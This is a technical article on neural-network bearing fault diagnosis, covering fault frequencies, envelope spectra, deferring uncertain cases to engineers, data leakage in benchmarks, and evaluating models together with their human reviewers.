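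$$f_{\text{outer}} = \frac{n}{2}\, f_r \left(1 - \frac{d}{D}\cos\alpha\right), \qquad f_{\text{inner}} = \frac{n}{2}\, f_r \left(1 + \frac{d}{D}\cos\alpha\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of balls, $f_r$ the number of shaft turns per second, $d$ the ball diameter and $D$ the pitch diameter (the diameter of the circle through the centres of the balls). The contact angle $\alpha$ is the angle at which the balls press on the races. In an ordinary ball bearing with no load along the shaft, $\alpha$ is close to zero, so $\cos\alpha$ is about 1.

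Suppose the motor has the same bearing as the drive end of Case Western Reserve University's test rig, an SKF 6205 with nine balls. The university lists a ball diameter of 0.3126 inches and a pitch diameter of 1.537 inches, a ratio of 0.2034. At 29.95 turns a second,

$$f_{\text{outer}} = 4.5 \times 29.95 \times 0.7966 = 107.4 \text{ Hz}$$

$$f_{\text{inner}} = 4.5 \times 29.95 \times 1.2034 = 162.2 \text{ Hz}$$

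The difference comes from the motion of the balls. The nine balls travel around the bearing with the cage at 11.9 turns a second, so a ball passes a fixed point on the outer race about 107 times a second. The inner race turns with the shaft, 18.0 turns a second faster than the cage, so a point on it meets a ball about 162 times a second.

The formulas for the cage and for a damaged ball, which strikes both races each time it spins, are

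$$f_{\text{cage}} = \frac{f_r}{2}\left(1 - \frac{d}{D}\cos\alpha\right), \qquad f_{\text{ball}} = \frac{D}{d}\, f_r \left(1 - \frac{d^2}{D^2}\cos^2\alpha\right)$$

| Damaged part | Frequency (Hz) | Typical extra peaks |
|---|---|---|
| Outer race | 107.4 | Multiples, such as 214.7 |
| Inner race | 162.2 | 29.95 Hz to either side, at 132.2 and 192.1 |
| Ball | 141.2 | 11.9 Hz to either side, at 129.2 and 153.1 |
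| Cage | 11.9 | Multiples, such as 23.9 |

The extra peaks appear because the impacts get stronger and weaker, once per turn of the shaft if the inner race is pitted and once per turn of the cage if a ball is damaged.

These frequencies may be hard to find in an ordinary spectrum. Each impact makes the housing ring at a much higher frequency, often several thousand hertz, and most of the energy appears there. To find the impact rate, the engineer computes an envelope spectrum:

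1. Filter the signal to keep only the band in which the housing rings.
2. Trace the outline, or envelope, of the bursts.
3. Calculate the spectrum of that outline, which has peaks at the rate of the bursts.

An engineer examining a deferred case needs a longer recording than the network's window. The window is 512 samples at 12,000 samples a second, so its spectrum has a frequency spacing of about 23 Hz, and it holds only four or five outer-race impacts. Ten seconds of signal reduces the spacing to 0.1 Hz.

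Suppose the envelope spectrum has peaks at 106.8, 213.6 and 320.4 Hz, and none near 162 Hz. Real peaks often differ from the calculated values by a percent or two, because the balls slide a little as well as roll. These peaks suggest a fault in the outer race, which the network ranked second. The engineer should still check the other frequencies, because the bearing may have more than one fault.

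If no pattern is clear, the engineer can ask for a longer recording, a measurement under higher load or a sensor closer to the bearing. An empty envelope spectrum does not prove the bearing is healthy, because smooth wear may cause no regular impacts. If the signal remains unclear and a failure would be expensive, the next step is an inspection.

### Checking the network's diagnosis automatically

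Software can make a similar comparison before a case reaches the engineer. Chen and colleagues' network has one output for the fault, a second that estimates the fault frequency and a third that marks where impacts occur in the signal. The software compares the estimated frequency with the theoretical one for the fault the network has named:

$$|\Delta f| = |f_{\text{estimated}} - f_{\text{theoretical}}(\hat{y})|$$

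For example, if the network diagnoses an inner-race fault on the motor above but estimates a frequency of 110 Hz, the deviation is 52.2 Hz. The two outputs conflict, even if the diagnosis has a high confidence score.

A network could pass this check by memorising one frequency for each fault. To discourage this, Chen and colleagues stretched or compressed some training signals in time and changed the target frequency to match.

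They tested the check on Paderborn University recordings made at one speed and Jiangnan University recordings made at three speeds. The table covers only windows that the network diagnosed as faulty.

| Deviation (Hz) | Paderborn: errors / windows | Error rate (%) | Jiangnan: errors / windows | Error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 5 / 14,315 | 0.03 | 1 / 1,008 | 0.10 |
| 5–10 | 9 / 1,720 | 0.52 | 3 / 418 | 0.72 |
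| 10–20 | 11 / 658 | 1.67 | 4 / 263 | 1.52 |
| Over 20 | 205 / 1,339 | 15.31 | 7 / 65 | 10.77 |

Softmax confidence was still the better score overall. Its AUROC for separating wrong diagnoses from right ones was 0.983 on the Paderborn data, compared with 0.970 for the frequency deviation, and 0.969 on the Jiangnan data, compared with 0.871.

The deviation is more useful for errors that the network makes with high confidence. A limit of 10 Hz flagged seven of the 14 wrong diagnoses with confidence above 99 percent on the Paderborn data, and two of three on the Jiangnan data. A system that accepts every diagnosis above 99 percent confidence would never defer these errors. Because the samples are small, seven out of 14 is compatible with a true detection rate of about 23 to 77 percent.

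The limit caught these nine errors by flagging 905 high-confidence windows on the Paderborn data and 278 on the Jiangnan data, or roughly 130 for each error. Fewer than 1 percent of the flagged diagnoses were wrong, but in the earlier cost example, a review was justified only when the chance of error was above 6 percent. A plant would need to combine windows from the same bearing into one case or use a stricter limit.

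The check also can't catch missed faults, because it applies only when the network diagnoses a fault. On the Paderborn data, the network classified 182 windows from damaged bearings as healthy. For most of the missed inner-race faults, the estimated frequency was also close to the value for a healthy bearing. The diagnosis and the frequency estimate use the same internal features, so both can be wrong in the same way.

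The estimated frequency is weaker evidence than the engineer's envelope spectrum. A Paderborn window lasts 16 milliseconds and covers only about 1.2 outer-race impacts, so the network can't measure their rate directly. Chen and colleagues suggest the network relies on the shape of the signal instead. Their tests used artificial damage, and the training and test windows came from the same bearings, so the check may work less well on a new machine.

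### How far vibration analysts agree

The three analysts in SymphonyAI's test had two to four years of experience. For each machine, they identified any faults, rated their severity and recommended a repair. On average, they agreed with a senior engineer about 78 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for the software.

The comparison favours the software because the senior engineer, who had 15 years of experience, produced the reference answers by correcting the software's own reports. Any software error that the engineer overlooked counted as correct, and an analyst who disagreed with it was marked wrong. SymphonyAI doesn't report how often the three analysts agreed, and nobody dismantled the machines to find out which diagnoses were right.

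The details are still useful for planning reviews. Of the faults the analysts missed, 67 percent were on machines with several faults, which suggests that the analysts tended to stop after finding the main one. The analysts spent an average of 130 hours each, or about 23 minutes per machine. SymphonyAI attributes 93 percent of the errors to confusion between slight and moderate severity. But it says that a difference of one severity level counted as correct, so the 93 percent figure is hard to interpret.

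### Reliance on the model's advice

An engineer who sees the network's diagnosis may follow it when it is wrong or reject it when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls these over-reliance and under-reliance. Most of the evidence on maintenance comes from students, and none of the experiments below gave practising vibration analysts wrong advice from a neural network.

Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency*, asked 24 chemical-engineering students to judge the condition of a valve, a pump and a cooler. A decision aid suggested an answer in each of 48 trials, and eight suggestions were wrong. In some trials, it also displayed the weight of each sensor reading, the rules behind its answer, or both. None of these displays significantly changed how often the students rejected wrong advice.

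Explanations may still be useful. Each student saw only two wrong suggestions with each display, and the results are compatible with the sensor weights multiplying the odds of rejecting a wrong answer by anything from 0.6 to 3.4, so the experiment could have missed a substantial benefit.

*Evaluating Technicians' Workload and Performance in Diagnosis for Corrective Maintenance* (2024) also tested students rather than technicians. The students had to find faulty parts in a model of a machine tool's sensor circuit. Fifteen used a fault tree, which gives a fixed order of checks, and 15 used a simulated AI system that displayed a failure probability for each part. The fault-tree group took 477 seconds on average and the AI group took 563. The AI group replaced seven working parts and the fault-tree group replaced three, but this difference could be due to chance.

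The AI system's probabilities were largely random, so the experiment provides little evidence about accurate advice. The paper attributes the delay mainly to the interface. It estimates that showing only two options would save 8.4 seconds and reduce mental effort by 15 percent, which modestly supports giving engineers a short list.

Results from other industrial tasks are mixed. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), correct advice from the system helped people find faults in images, while wrong advice either hurt their performance or had no effect. People showed little sign of over-relying on the system, possibly because it was unreliable enough to keep them cautious. *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System* describes a 1991 experiment in Norway in which an expert system helped nuclear-plant operators make better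 diagnoses on a simulator. That system followed written rules, so the result may not apply to neural networks.

A plant can test how well its engineers check AI diagnoses. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes exercises that check whether people notice mistakes in AI advice. Its main example is healthcare, and it reports no trial results. For bearings, a plant could attach a wrong diagnosis to an old recording whose true fault is known, which would put no working machine at risk.

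### What to show the engineer, and when

A review screen could present the case in this order:

1. The raw signal, the shaft speed and the condition of the sensor.
2. Earlier recordings at a similar speed and load.
3. The envelope spectrum, with the calculated fault frequencies marked.
4. A box for the engineer's first opinion.
5. The network's possible faults and their probabilities, any frequency deviation, and the reason for the deferral.
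6. A box for the final finding.

The engineer doesn't see the network's diagnosis until the fifth step, mainly so that their opinion is independent. SymphonyAI's reference answers were not independent because the senior engineer started from the software's reports. Independent answers also let the plant compare the engineer with the network, which it needs to do when assigning cases.

There is less evidence that this order prevents over-reliance. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports an experiment outside engineering with 628 participants. Over-reliance scores were almost the same whether participants saw an explanation immediately (0.58) or after making a decision (0.59).

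Explanations of the network's reasoning should come with evidence the engineer can check. Li and Groth (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Diagnostic Reasoning for AI-Based Fault Diagnosis in Safety-Critical Systems*, warn that a map of the inputs that influenced a diagnosis can look plausible without giving a valid cause. For instance, a highlighted burst in the signal could come from a bearing fault or ordinary vibration elsewhere in the machine. A marked frequency of 107.4 Hz gives the engineer a definite value to look for.

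Engineers should treat written summaries with the same caution. Chen and colleagues used a small language model to turn the network's outputs into maintenance reports. Even when the model had detailed instructions, 10 to 12 percent of its reports contained claims that the data didn't support, including invented estimates of the bearing's remaining life. Further training reduced this to 2 percent of 200 reports. The measured values should therefore stay on the screen beside any generated text.

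### The review record

The final finding needs enough options to describe what the engineer actually concluded:

- **Known fault:** one of the network's classes, whether or not it matches the network's diagnosis.
- **Several faults:** each one listed separately.
- **New fault:** damage that is not among the network's classes.
- **No fault found:** the engineer considers the machine healthy.
- **Bad recording:** a sensor, cable or setting caused the problem.
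- **Cannot tell:** the evidence doesn't settle the question.

Without the option to record "cannot tell", an engineer who is unsure has to guess, and the guess looks like any other diagnosis in the record. "Cannot tell" must also stay separate from "no fault found", or unresolved cases will later be mistaken for examples of healthy machines.

The record should separate the engineer's opinion from what a technician finds on dismantling the bearing. For the example, it might contain:

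| Field | At review | After replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Network's diagnosis | Inner race 0.50, outer race 0.47 | Unchanged |
| Engineer's first opinion | Outer-race fault | Unchanged |
| Final finding | Outer-race fault, moderate | Pit in outer race, no other damage |
| Evidence | Peaks at 106.8, 213.6 and 320.4 Hz | Photographs of the dismantled bearing |
| Status | Engineer's opinion | Confirmed on dismantling |
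| Recordings covered | 3 to 24 March | Unchanged |

The second entry should not overwrite the first, because the difference between them directly measures the engineer's accuracy. Maintworld's *The Use and Misuse of Vibration Analysis* criticizes analysts for sometimes failing to investigate how they made a wrong diagnosis or missed a fault.

Confirmed cases are a biased sample of all reviews because technicians mostly dismantle bearings that an engineer considers damaged and rarely check a finding of "no fault". A plant can partly correct this bias by examining apparently healthy bearings it replaces during scheduled maintenance.

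The dates matter because a finding may not apply to every recording from the machine. In the maintenance notes used in *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance*, an entry about a faulty cable may follow weeks of normal signals. Applying the cable fault label to the whole period would mark normal recordings as faulty. The engineer can instead select only the recordings that support the finding and leave the rest unlabelled.

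## Testing the model and its reviewers together

A test of the model alone can't establish how often a plant will act on a wrong diagnosis, because engineers decide the deferred cases. The total error combines both:

$$\text{total error} = \text{coverage} \times \text{risk on accepted cases} + (1 - \text{coverage}) \times e$$

where $e$ is the engineers' error rate on deferred cases.

Suppose a model gets 400 of 10,000 cases wrong. The system accepts 90 percent of its diagnoses, and 1 percent of those are wrong, so 90 errors are among the 9,000 accepted cases and the other 310 are among the 1,000 deferred to engineers. If the engineers get 10 percent of the deferred cases wrong, they make 100 errors. The total is 190 errors, or 1.9 percent, compared with 4 percent for the model alone.

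Deferral increases the number of errors if the engineers' error rate exceeds 31 percent, because the model would have got only 310 of those 1,000 cases wrong. Muric and Minton assume a perfect reviewer in their framework. In this example, that assumption would give 90 errors, less than half the real total.

Estimating the engineers' error rate also requires a reasonably large sample. If they get 5 of 50 deferred cases wrong, their true error rate could be from about 3 to 22 percent, which puts the total error between 1.2 and 3.1 percent.

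Engineers can correct the model's errors, but they can also introduce new ones. In the example, they might correct 250 of the 310 errors and misdiagnose 40 of the 690 cases that the model diagnosed correctly. That leaves 60 + 40 = 100 errors. If they instead corrected 210 and introduced none, 100 errors would still remain, all of them the model's. This could mean that the engineers rely on the model too much.

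*On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) has a similar calculation for a language task. It combines a model that was right on 88.7 percent of cases with experts who were right on only 34.2 percent of the rest, for a joint score of 92.6 percent. Even these experts raised the score, because the calculation assumes that the system defers only the model's errors. Real systems also defer many correct diagnoses. In the example above, engineers who corrected only a third of the 310 errors would lower overall accuracy if they got more than 15 percent of the other 690 cases wrong.

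*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to estimate how deferral affects accuracy. If the records contain both the model's and the engineer's diagnosis of each deferred case, a plant can compare the two directly. If they contain only the engineer's, it can compare cases just above and just below the deferral threshold. These should be about equally hard, so a jump in accuracy at the threshold estimates the effect there. That estimate may not apply to cases far above the threshold, so it is better to record both diagnoses.

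### Reviewers who know that the model has deferred

Simulations of deferral often use error rates from people working without AI. This assumes that people make the same decisions when they are told that the model has deferred.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in an online survey. The clinicians chose treatments for patients with breathing failure, first for three patients without AI and then for six with it. The breathing failure could have any combination of three causes. One randomly assigned group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the message "the model defers to you" replaced every wrong prediction and a few correct ones. The table covers only the predictions that the deferring system would withhold.

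| Setting | Correct decisions (%) | Needed treatments missed (%) | Unneeded treatments given (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62 | 31 | 40 |
| Predictions shown, mostly wrong | 50 | 41 | 55 |
| Predictions withheld, with a deferral message | 55 | 42 | 41 |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but the clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. They may have taken the message as a sign that the condition was absent, although they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Missed treatments increased by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, but Jabbour and colleagues did not test whether this difference could be due to chance.

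The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice may have affected the comparison. The clinicians also saw predictions for some causes beside the deferral message for others. A bearing monitor with a separate output for each fault could likewise report an inner-race fault while deferring on the outer race. An engineer might then stop looking after confirming the inner-race fault. A plant should therefore measure how often its engineers miss faults with the screen and messages they will see in normal work.

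### Data leakage

The total error is only useful if the test cases resemble future ones. Data leakage can make the model look much better than it is. The most obvious kind occurs when windows from one recording appear in both the training and test data. Leakage can also occur, less obviously, when the recordings are different but come from the same physical bearing, often at another load. Each bearing has its own quirks, so a network can learn to recognise the bearing and recall its label without learning the signs of the fault.

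*Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* demonstrates this with 48 simulated bearings. Three features carried information about the fault, and 48 others each identified one bearing. No classifier could exceed 90.3 percent accuracy on new bearings, but two simple classifiers exceeded it on new samples from the training bearings. The more flexible of the two looked better in this leaked test but did worse on new bearings when the training data included at least four bearings.

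The team then measured the effect on real recordings. They kept each trained network fixed and changed only the test data, so having fewer training bearings to choose from can't explain the lower scores.

The measure was macro AUROC: the AUROC for telling windows with a fault from windows without it, averaged over the fault types. Guessing would score 50 percent. These are the results for a convolutional network that received the frequency spectrum of each window:

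| Test data | Case Western (%) | Paderborn (%) | Ottawa, constant speed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later parts of the training recordings | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Training bearings under another condition | 99.96 | 92.27 | 94.15 |
| Bearings absent from training | 64.34 | 61.25 | 90.21 |

For the Case Western data, each network trained on three recordings with the same fault size and load: one inner-race, one outer-race and one ball fault. The 99.96 percent comes from testing on the same three bearings at other loads, and the 64.34 percent from testing on bearings with other fault sizes. In the Ottawa test, the other condition was a more severe fault, and only some of the test recordings came from training bearings, which may be why the difference is smaller.

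The Case Western drop reflects a change in fault size as well as a change of bearing, because each fault size in that dataset comes from a different bearing. Training on one bearing per fault is also an extreme case. In a separate experiment with 12 damaged bearings in the training data, the best network scored 74.5 percent on unseen bearings. A random forest, an older method that combines many decision trees, scored 85.1 percent using features such as the strength of the vibration at the fault frequencies.

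Even 85.1 percent would mean many false alarms. When the threshold was set to catch 90 percent of outer-race faults, the random forest also flagged 42 percent of the windows that had no such fault.

Leakage can also hide which design is best. On unseen Paderborn bearings, the network scored 77.0 percent with envelope spectra, 61.3 percent with ordinary spectra and 54.3 percent with the raw signal. On later parts of the training recordings, it scored above 98 percent with all three.

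Accuracy falls in a similar way. *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (Rosa, Braga and Silva, 2024) describes earlier work in which networks scored 95 percent when researchers split the Case Western recordings by load, but 53 percent when they split them by fault size. Even the 53 percent may be too high, because the dataset has only one pair of healthy bearings, which was in both the training and test data.

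The problem is still common. *Towards a more realistic evaluation* examined 18 bearing papers from 2025. Eight split their data at random, nine split by operating condition, and one didn't describe its split. Sixteen of the 18 reported results above 98 percent.

### Thresholds chosen on leaked data

Leakage affects the threshold as well as the reported accuracy. Suppose a network gets 1 percent of leaked validation windows wrong and the risk target is 3 percent. The network meets the target without deferring any windows, so the threshold chosen from the risk–coverage curve is the highest uncertainty score in the validation data. On new bearings, the network might get 30 percent of windows wrong, and the system would accept every error whose score did not exceed that threshold.

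A confidence bound on the risk doesn't correct for leakage, because the error rate on leaked windows really is low. Leakage also distorts calibration temperatures and cutoffs for prediction sets. Before relying on thresholds from studies that split windows at random, such as Jalayer and colleagues' comparison of ensembles, a plant therefore needs to reset them on new bearings.

### A test protocol

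A plant can test the model and its engineers together in six steps:

1. Split the data by machine, so that all recordings from one machine go into only one of the training, validation and test sets.
2. Fix the threshold on the validation machines, along with the calibration temperature and the rule for grouping windows into cases. Leave them unchanged once testing starts.
3. Run the model on the test machines and send the deferred cases to engineers, who work with their usual screen and time limits.
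4. Report coverage and risk separately for each fault and operating condition.
5. Count the damaged machines that the system accepted as healthy.
6. Once the system is in service, check a random sample of the diagnoses it accepts.

The data split should match the intended use. If the plant will only replace bearings on machines it already monitors, it can split by bearing. Industrial records often identify the sensor but not the bearing, in which case *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* suggests splitting by sensor. Splitting by groups of neighbouring sensors is safer, because a sensor can pick up vibration from a nearby bearing. A model meant for new machines needs a split by machine.

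The next table shows why the fourth and fifth steps matter. It divides the earlier 10,000 cases by the machine's true condition, using invented figures.

| True condition | Cases | Accepted | Coverage (%) | Errors among accepted | Risk (%) | Faults accepted as healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 9,400 | 8,620 | 91.7 | 40 | 0.5 | – |
| Inner-race fault | 250 | 170 | 68.0 | 10 | 5.9 | 4 |
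| Outer-race fault | 250 | 170 | 68.0 | 10 | 5.9 | 6 |
| Ball fault | 100 | 40 | 40.0 | 30 | 75.0 | 25 |
| All | 10,000 | 9,000 | 90.0 | 90 | 1.0 | 35 |

The overall risk is 1 percent, but the model is wrong on 30 of the 40 ball faults it decides itself. The system also accepts 35 faults as healthy. If the engineers miss 10 percent of the 220 faults they receive, that adds 22 missed faults. The plant then misses 57 of 600 faults, or 9.5 percent, although its total error is 1.9 percent.

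Once the system is in service, nobody knows the true condition of most accepted cases, so the plant needs an audit. The system in the table accepts 8,615 diagnoses of "healthy", including the 35 missed faults. A random sample of 300 would contain about one missed fault on average, and nearly 30 percent of such samples would contain none. Even if an audit found none, there could still be about 85 among the 8,615. A small audit can therefore detect a serious problem but can't confirm a low miss rate.

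The plant can improve the audit by checking more of the cases just below the threshold, where errors should be more common. If it checks one in 10 of those and one in 100 of the rest, each missed fault among the rest must count ten times as much in the estimate as one found near the threshold. It shouldn't skip the rest, because they include the errors the model makes with high confidence. The check should also use new evidence, such as an inspection or several more months of recordings, since an engineer who looks at the same short signal may make the same mistake as the model.

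### How many machines a test needs

A test with thousands of windows can contain very little independent evidence. In one of the Ottawa experiments, up to 240 test windows came from 24 recordings of eight bearings. A standard formula from survey sampling estimates how many independent windows a test is worth:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of windows, $m$ is the number from each machine, and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors on the same machine. The correlation is zero if the errors are independent, and one if the model gets either all or none of a machine's windows wrong.

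Suppose a test has 10,000 windows from ten machines and $\rho$ is 0.1. The effective number is 10,000 / 100.9, or about 99. If the observed risk is 3 percent, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points. Treating all the windows as independent would give a margin of only 0.3 points.

More windows from the same ten machines would hardly help, since even 100,000 would have an effective number of only about 100. Even if the model works well on all ten machines, it could still fail on up to 26 percent of new, similar machines, at 95 percent confidence. Lowering that limit to 5 percent would require testing 59 machines without a failure.

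With few machines, the result also depends on which ones are in the test set. When *Towards a more realistic evaluation* repeated its Paderborn test on unseen bearings with 20 different splits, the AUROC averaged 61 percent with a standard deviation of 18 points. A single split could easily have given a result near 80 percent or below 50. Repeating the test with different machines held out shows this variation, but it isn't a substitute for having more machines.

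### Six changes in operating conditions

Baddou and colleagues tested how well a model's confidence reveals its errors when operating conditions change. They trained each model on Paderborn recordings made under one condition and tested it on recordings made with a different speed, torque or radial force, which presses the shaft sideways against the bearing.

Two networks identified the type of fault. One used only the vibration and motor-current signals, while the other also received nine features based mainly on the vibration at the expected fault frequencies. The system flagged a window for review if the networks disagreed or the confidence was below 0.8.

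| Change from training to test | Accuracy, signals only (%) | Accuracy, with extra features (%) | Flagged (%) | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, 900 to 1,500 rpm | 92.9 | 53.9 | 57.7 | Use with periodic monitoring |
| Speed, 1,500 to 900 rpm | 92.5 | 69.2 | 58.9 | Use with periodic monitoring |
| Torque, 0.1 to 0.7 newton-metres | 45.3 | 69.1 | 38.2 | Adapt the model first |
| Torque, 0.7 to 0.1 newton-metres | 98.2 | 98.3 | 9.2 | Use autonomously |
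| Force, 400 to 1,000 newtons | 99.5 | 99.8 | 7.9 | Use autonomously |
| Force, 1,000 to 400 newtons | 94.0 | 99.8 | 16.5 | Use autonomously |

The direction of a change can matter as much as its size. Both networks did well when the torque fell, but when it rose they labelled most inner-race faults as outer-race faults.

Baddou and colleagues don't report the risk on accepted windows, but we can calculate a minimum from the table if all the figures cover the same windows. The system accepts a window only when both networks agree. When the torque rose, it accepted 61.8 percent of windows, but the signals-only network was right on only 45.3 percent. The system must therefore have accepted wrong diagnoses for at least 16.5 percent of all windows, or about 27 percent of those it accepted.

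After the speed increase, the system had the opposite problem. It flagged 57.7 percent of windows, but the signals-only network had correctly diagnosed at least 87 percent of those. An operator who looked only at the share of flagged windows would have trusted the system more after the torque increase, even though it made far more errors then than after the speed increase.

The recommendations avoid this mistake because they also depend on accuracy under the new condition. A plant would therefore need labelled recordings from that condition to make the same assessment.

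The results also vary between training runs. Baddou and colleagues repeated the torque increase with three random starting points. The network with extra features averaged 49.0 percent, well below the 69.1 percent in the table. After the speed increase, its average was 67.0 percent, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points.

All these figures may be too high for new bearings. Baddou and colleagues did not split any recording between the training and test data, but they used only one bearing for each condition (healthy, inner race, outer race and both races), so the same four bearings appeared in both. Using the same bearings isolates the effect of the operating conditions, but it is also bearing-level leakage. A separate fault detector raised no false alarms under any of the six changes, but every healthy window came from a bearing it had trained on. Even with this leakage, the detector missed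 a quarter of the faulty windows when the speed fell from 1,500 to 900 revolutions per minute.

### Trials in working plants

Plant data include production loads and natural wear, but often contain few confirmed faults. In *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Fault Diagnosis*, Oner and Bayraktar (2026) monitored two presses at a car-parts factory for twelve months, one with a damaged gear and one healthy. The best of six classifiers, a random forest, distinguished damaged from healthy operation with 95 percent accuracy.

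Because only one press had the damage, a classifier could have scored well by recognising the press. The trial's other result is harder to explain this way, since it compared teeth on the same gear. Oner and Bayraktar matched the vibration to the shaft's angle and located damage near one of the gear's 96 teeth, which a physical inspection confirmed. But the team already knew the gear was worn, so the trial didn't test whether the system would have given an early warning.

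Other field studies had no confirmed faults to test against. *Smart Monitoring of Power Transformers in Substation 4.0* collected data from working transformers, but they were fairly new and had no significant faults, so it tested its model on simulated data. *HydroPrior*, a warning method for hydropower bearings, was tested on how many rapid changes in vibration its alerts covered and how many false alarms it raised. These changes stood in for faults, and the paper says checking the warnings against real faults will require maintenance logs.

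*Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* used industrial recordings with maintenance notes. Its language-model system raised one false alarm and one redundant alarm in 20 tests on mostly healthy signals. One false alarm in 20 tests is compatible with a true rate from almost zero to 25 percent. According to the paper, the system would raise more false alarms if it ran longer on healthy machines. A rate per machine per month would therefore be more useful to a plant.

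None of these four studies measured the total error of a model and the engineers who review its deferred cases. A plant could measure this by running the system alongside its normal inspections for several months. Engineers would review the deferred cases while inspections continued on every machine, including those the model had accepted as healthy. The inspection findings would help establish which diagnoses were right.

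## Tracing a wrong diagnosis back to the training data

In the earlier motor example, the network ranked an inner-race fault first, but the technician who dismantled the bearing found a pit in the outer race. To trace an error like this, a team can check six common causes in this order:

| Check | Possible cause | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failed sensor | The raw signal is flat, cut off or mostly electrical noise, and a second sensor on the machine shows no change |
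| 2 | New operating condition | The speed or load is outside the range in the training data, and the damage is of a known type |
| 3 | Missing fault class | The inspection found damage that is not among the network's classes |
| 4 | Overlapping classes | Similar training windows come from both classes and have the right labels, and the network confuses the classes in both directions |
| 5 | Wrong label | Similar or influential training windows have a label that their own spectrum or repair record contradicts |
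| 6 | Model defect | The training data contain many similar windows with the right label, but the network still gets the case wrong |

The team checks the sensor first because a bad signal makes every later comparison meaningless. It checks the model last because much of the evidence for a defect there comes from ruling out other causes. Two tests can also detect a defect directly. The team can run some training windows through the plant's software. If the network now misdiagnoses windows that it got right during training, the software probably prepares the signal differently, for example by rescaling it. The team can also retrain the network several times from different random starting weights. If most of the new networks diagnose the case correctly, the original training run was probably at fault.

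Overlapping classes and wrong labels are hard to tell apart when a fault develops gradually. *Fault Diagnosis using eXplainable AI* (2022) describes a bearing test that ran until failure, with labels assigned by hand. The network classified 97.7 percent of the healthy signals and 98.5 percent of the outer-race signals correctly, but it confused some signals from the two classes. The paper calls this acceptable because signals from the start of the fault may resemble healthy ones. Errors on signals recorded close to the date when the label changes from "healthy" to "faulty" suggest overlap or a badly chosen date, while errors on signals recorded weeks away from it need another explanation.

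One error can also have several causes, such as a new speed and too few outer-race recordings. The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty may help in choosing which check to try first, but it is too unreliable to replace the checks.

### Sorting the cases by cause

The engineer's review makes the trace possible because it is often the first evidence that a diagnosis was wrong. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning*, Ren and colleagues connect review and tracing in a framework called UU-DLF. It lets a person intervene when the model fails on an abnormal case, then uses traceability analysis to improve the existing model. Within this framework, a method called SAEU estimates both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in an ordinary network with fixed weights. It uses a multivariate Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution over several quantities at once, to avoid the complexity of a Bayesian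 neural network. Ren and colleagues demonstrated the framework in experiments on a gearbox and on an aero engine's bevel gears, which connect shafts at an angle.

Software can do part of the sorting. Sun, van Breugel and colleagues (2022), in *What is Flagged in Uncertainty Quantification?*, measure how closely a window $x$ resembles a set of labelled windows $S$:

$$p(x \mid S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \kappa(h_x, h_s)$$

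Here $h_x$ and $h_s$ are the features that the network computes for the two windows, and $\kappa$ is a similarity that falls as the features move apart. The method uses this density to place uncertain cases in three groups:

- Cases unlike the training data have a lower density among the training windows than any training window has.
- Cases near a boundary resemble validation windows that the network correctly assigned to a different class.
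- Cases in a region of known errors resemble validation windows that wrongly received the same diagnosis.

The motor window would be near a boundary if it resembled outer-race windows that the network had diagnosed correctly. If it also, or instead, resembled outer-race windows that the network had misdiagnosed as inner-race faults, it would be in a region of known errors.

Sun and colleagues suggest a different remedy for each group. For cases unlike the training data, they suggest collecting new labelled data from the same region. For cases near a boundary, further training, perhaps with more data, may separate the classes. Cases that are only in a region of known errors are harder to fix, and may need different features or a different training set.

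These groups narrow down the six causes but don't identify one. A failed sensor, a new speed and a new fault can all make a window unlike the training data. Wrong labels in the validation set can make correct diagnoses look like known errors. The limit for the first group depends on the most isolated training window, so one stray recording can make the test less sensitive. The experiments used artificial points and handwritten digits, so a plant would need to check the limits on its own machines.

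### The nearest training examples

A nearest-example search retrieves the training windows whose features are closest to those of the misdiagnosed case. The engineer can then compare their signals, labels, speeds and repair records. The software should show only the closest window from each recording. Otherwise, ten overlapping windows from the same fraction of a second could fill the list.

For the motor window, the results might point to one of these causes:

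| Nearest training windows | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Much further away than training windows usually are from each other | New operating condition or missing fault class |
| A mixture of inner-race and outer-race windows with the right labels | Overlapping classes |
| Windows with the label "inner race", recorded at the same speed, whose envelope spectra have peaks near 107 Hz | Wrong label |
| Outer-race windows with the right label | Model defect |

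The third result suggests a wrong label because 107 Hz is the outer-race frequency for this bearing and speed. Software could search for such conflicts using Chen and colleagues' frequency deviation, which needs no confirmed diagnosis. But their network learns its frequency estimates from targets based on the labels, so wrong labels can distort the estimates too. Their markers for individual impacts can't establish whether a label is wrong either, because they show when bursts occur but not whether the bursts repeat at a fault's rate. An envelope spectrum calculated directly from the recording is better evidence.

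Showing a typical example of each condition also helps. *Explainable AI guided unsupervised fault diagnostics for high-voltage circuit breakers* (2025) groups vibration signals by their features and picks the signals closest to the centre of each group. In these examples, high spring tension made the vibration weaker and shorter, while a worn damper made it stronger. An engineer can look for the same differences in a new signal.

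The error may have been caused by a distant training window rather than a nearby one. Finding the cause requires estimating how the diagnosis would have changed if the network had trained without a given window.
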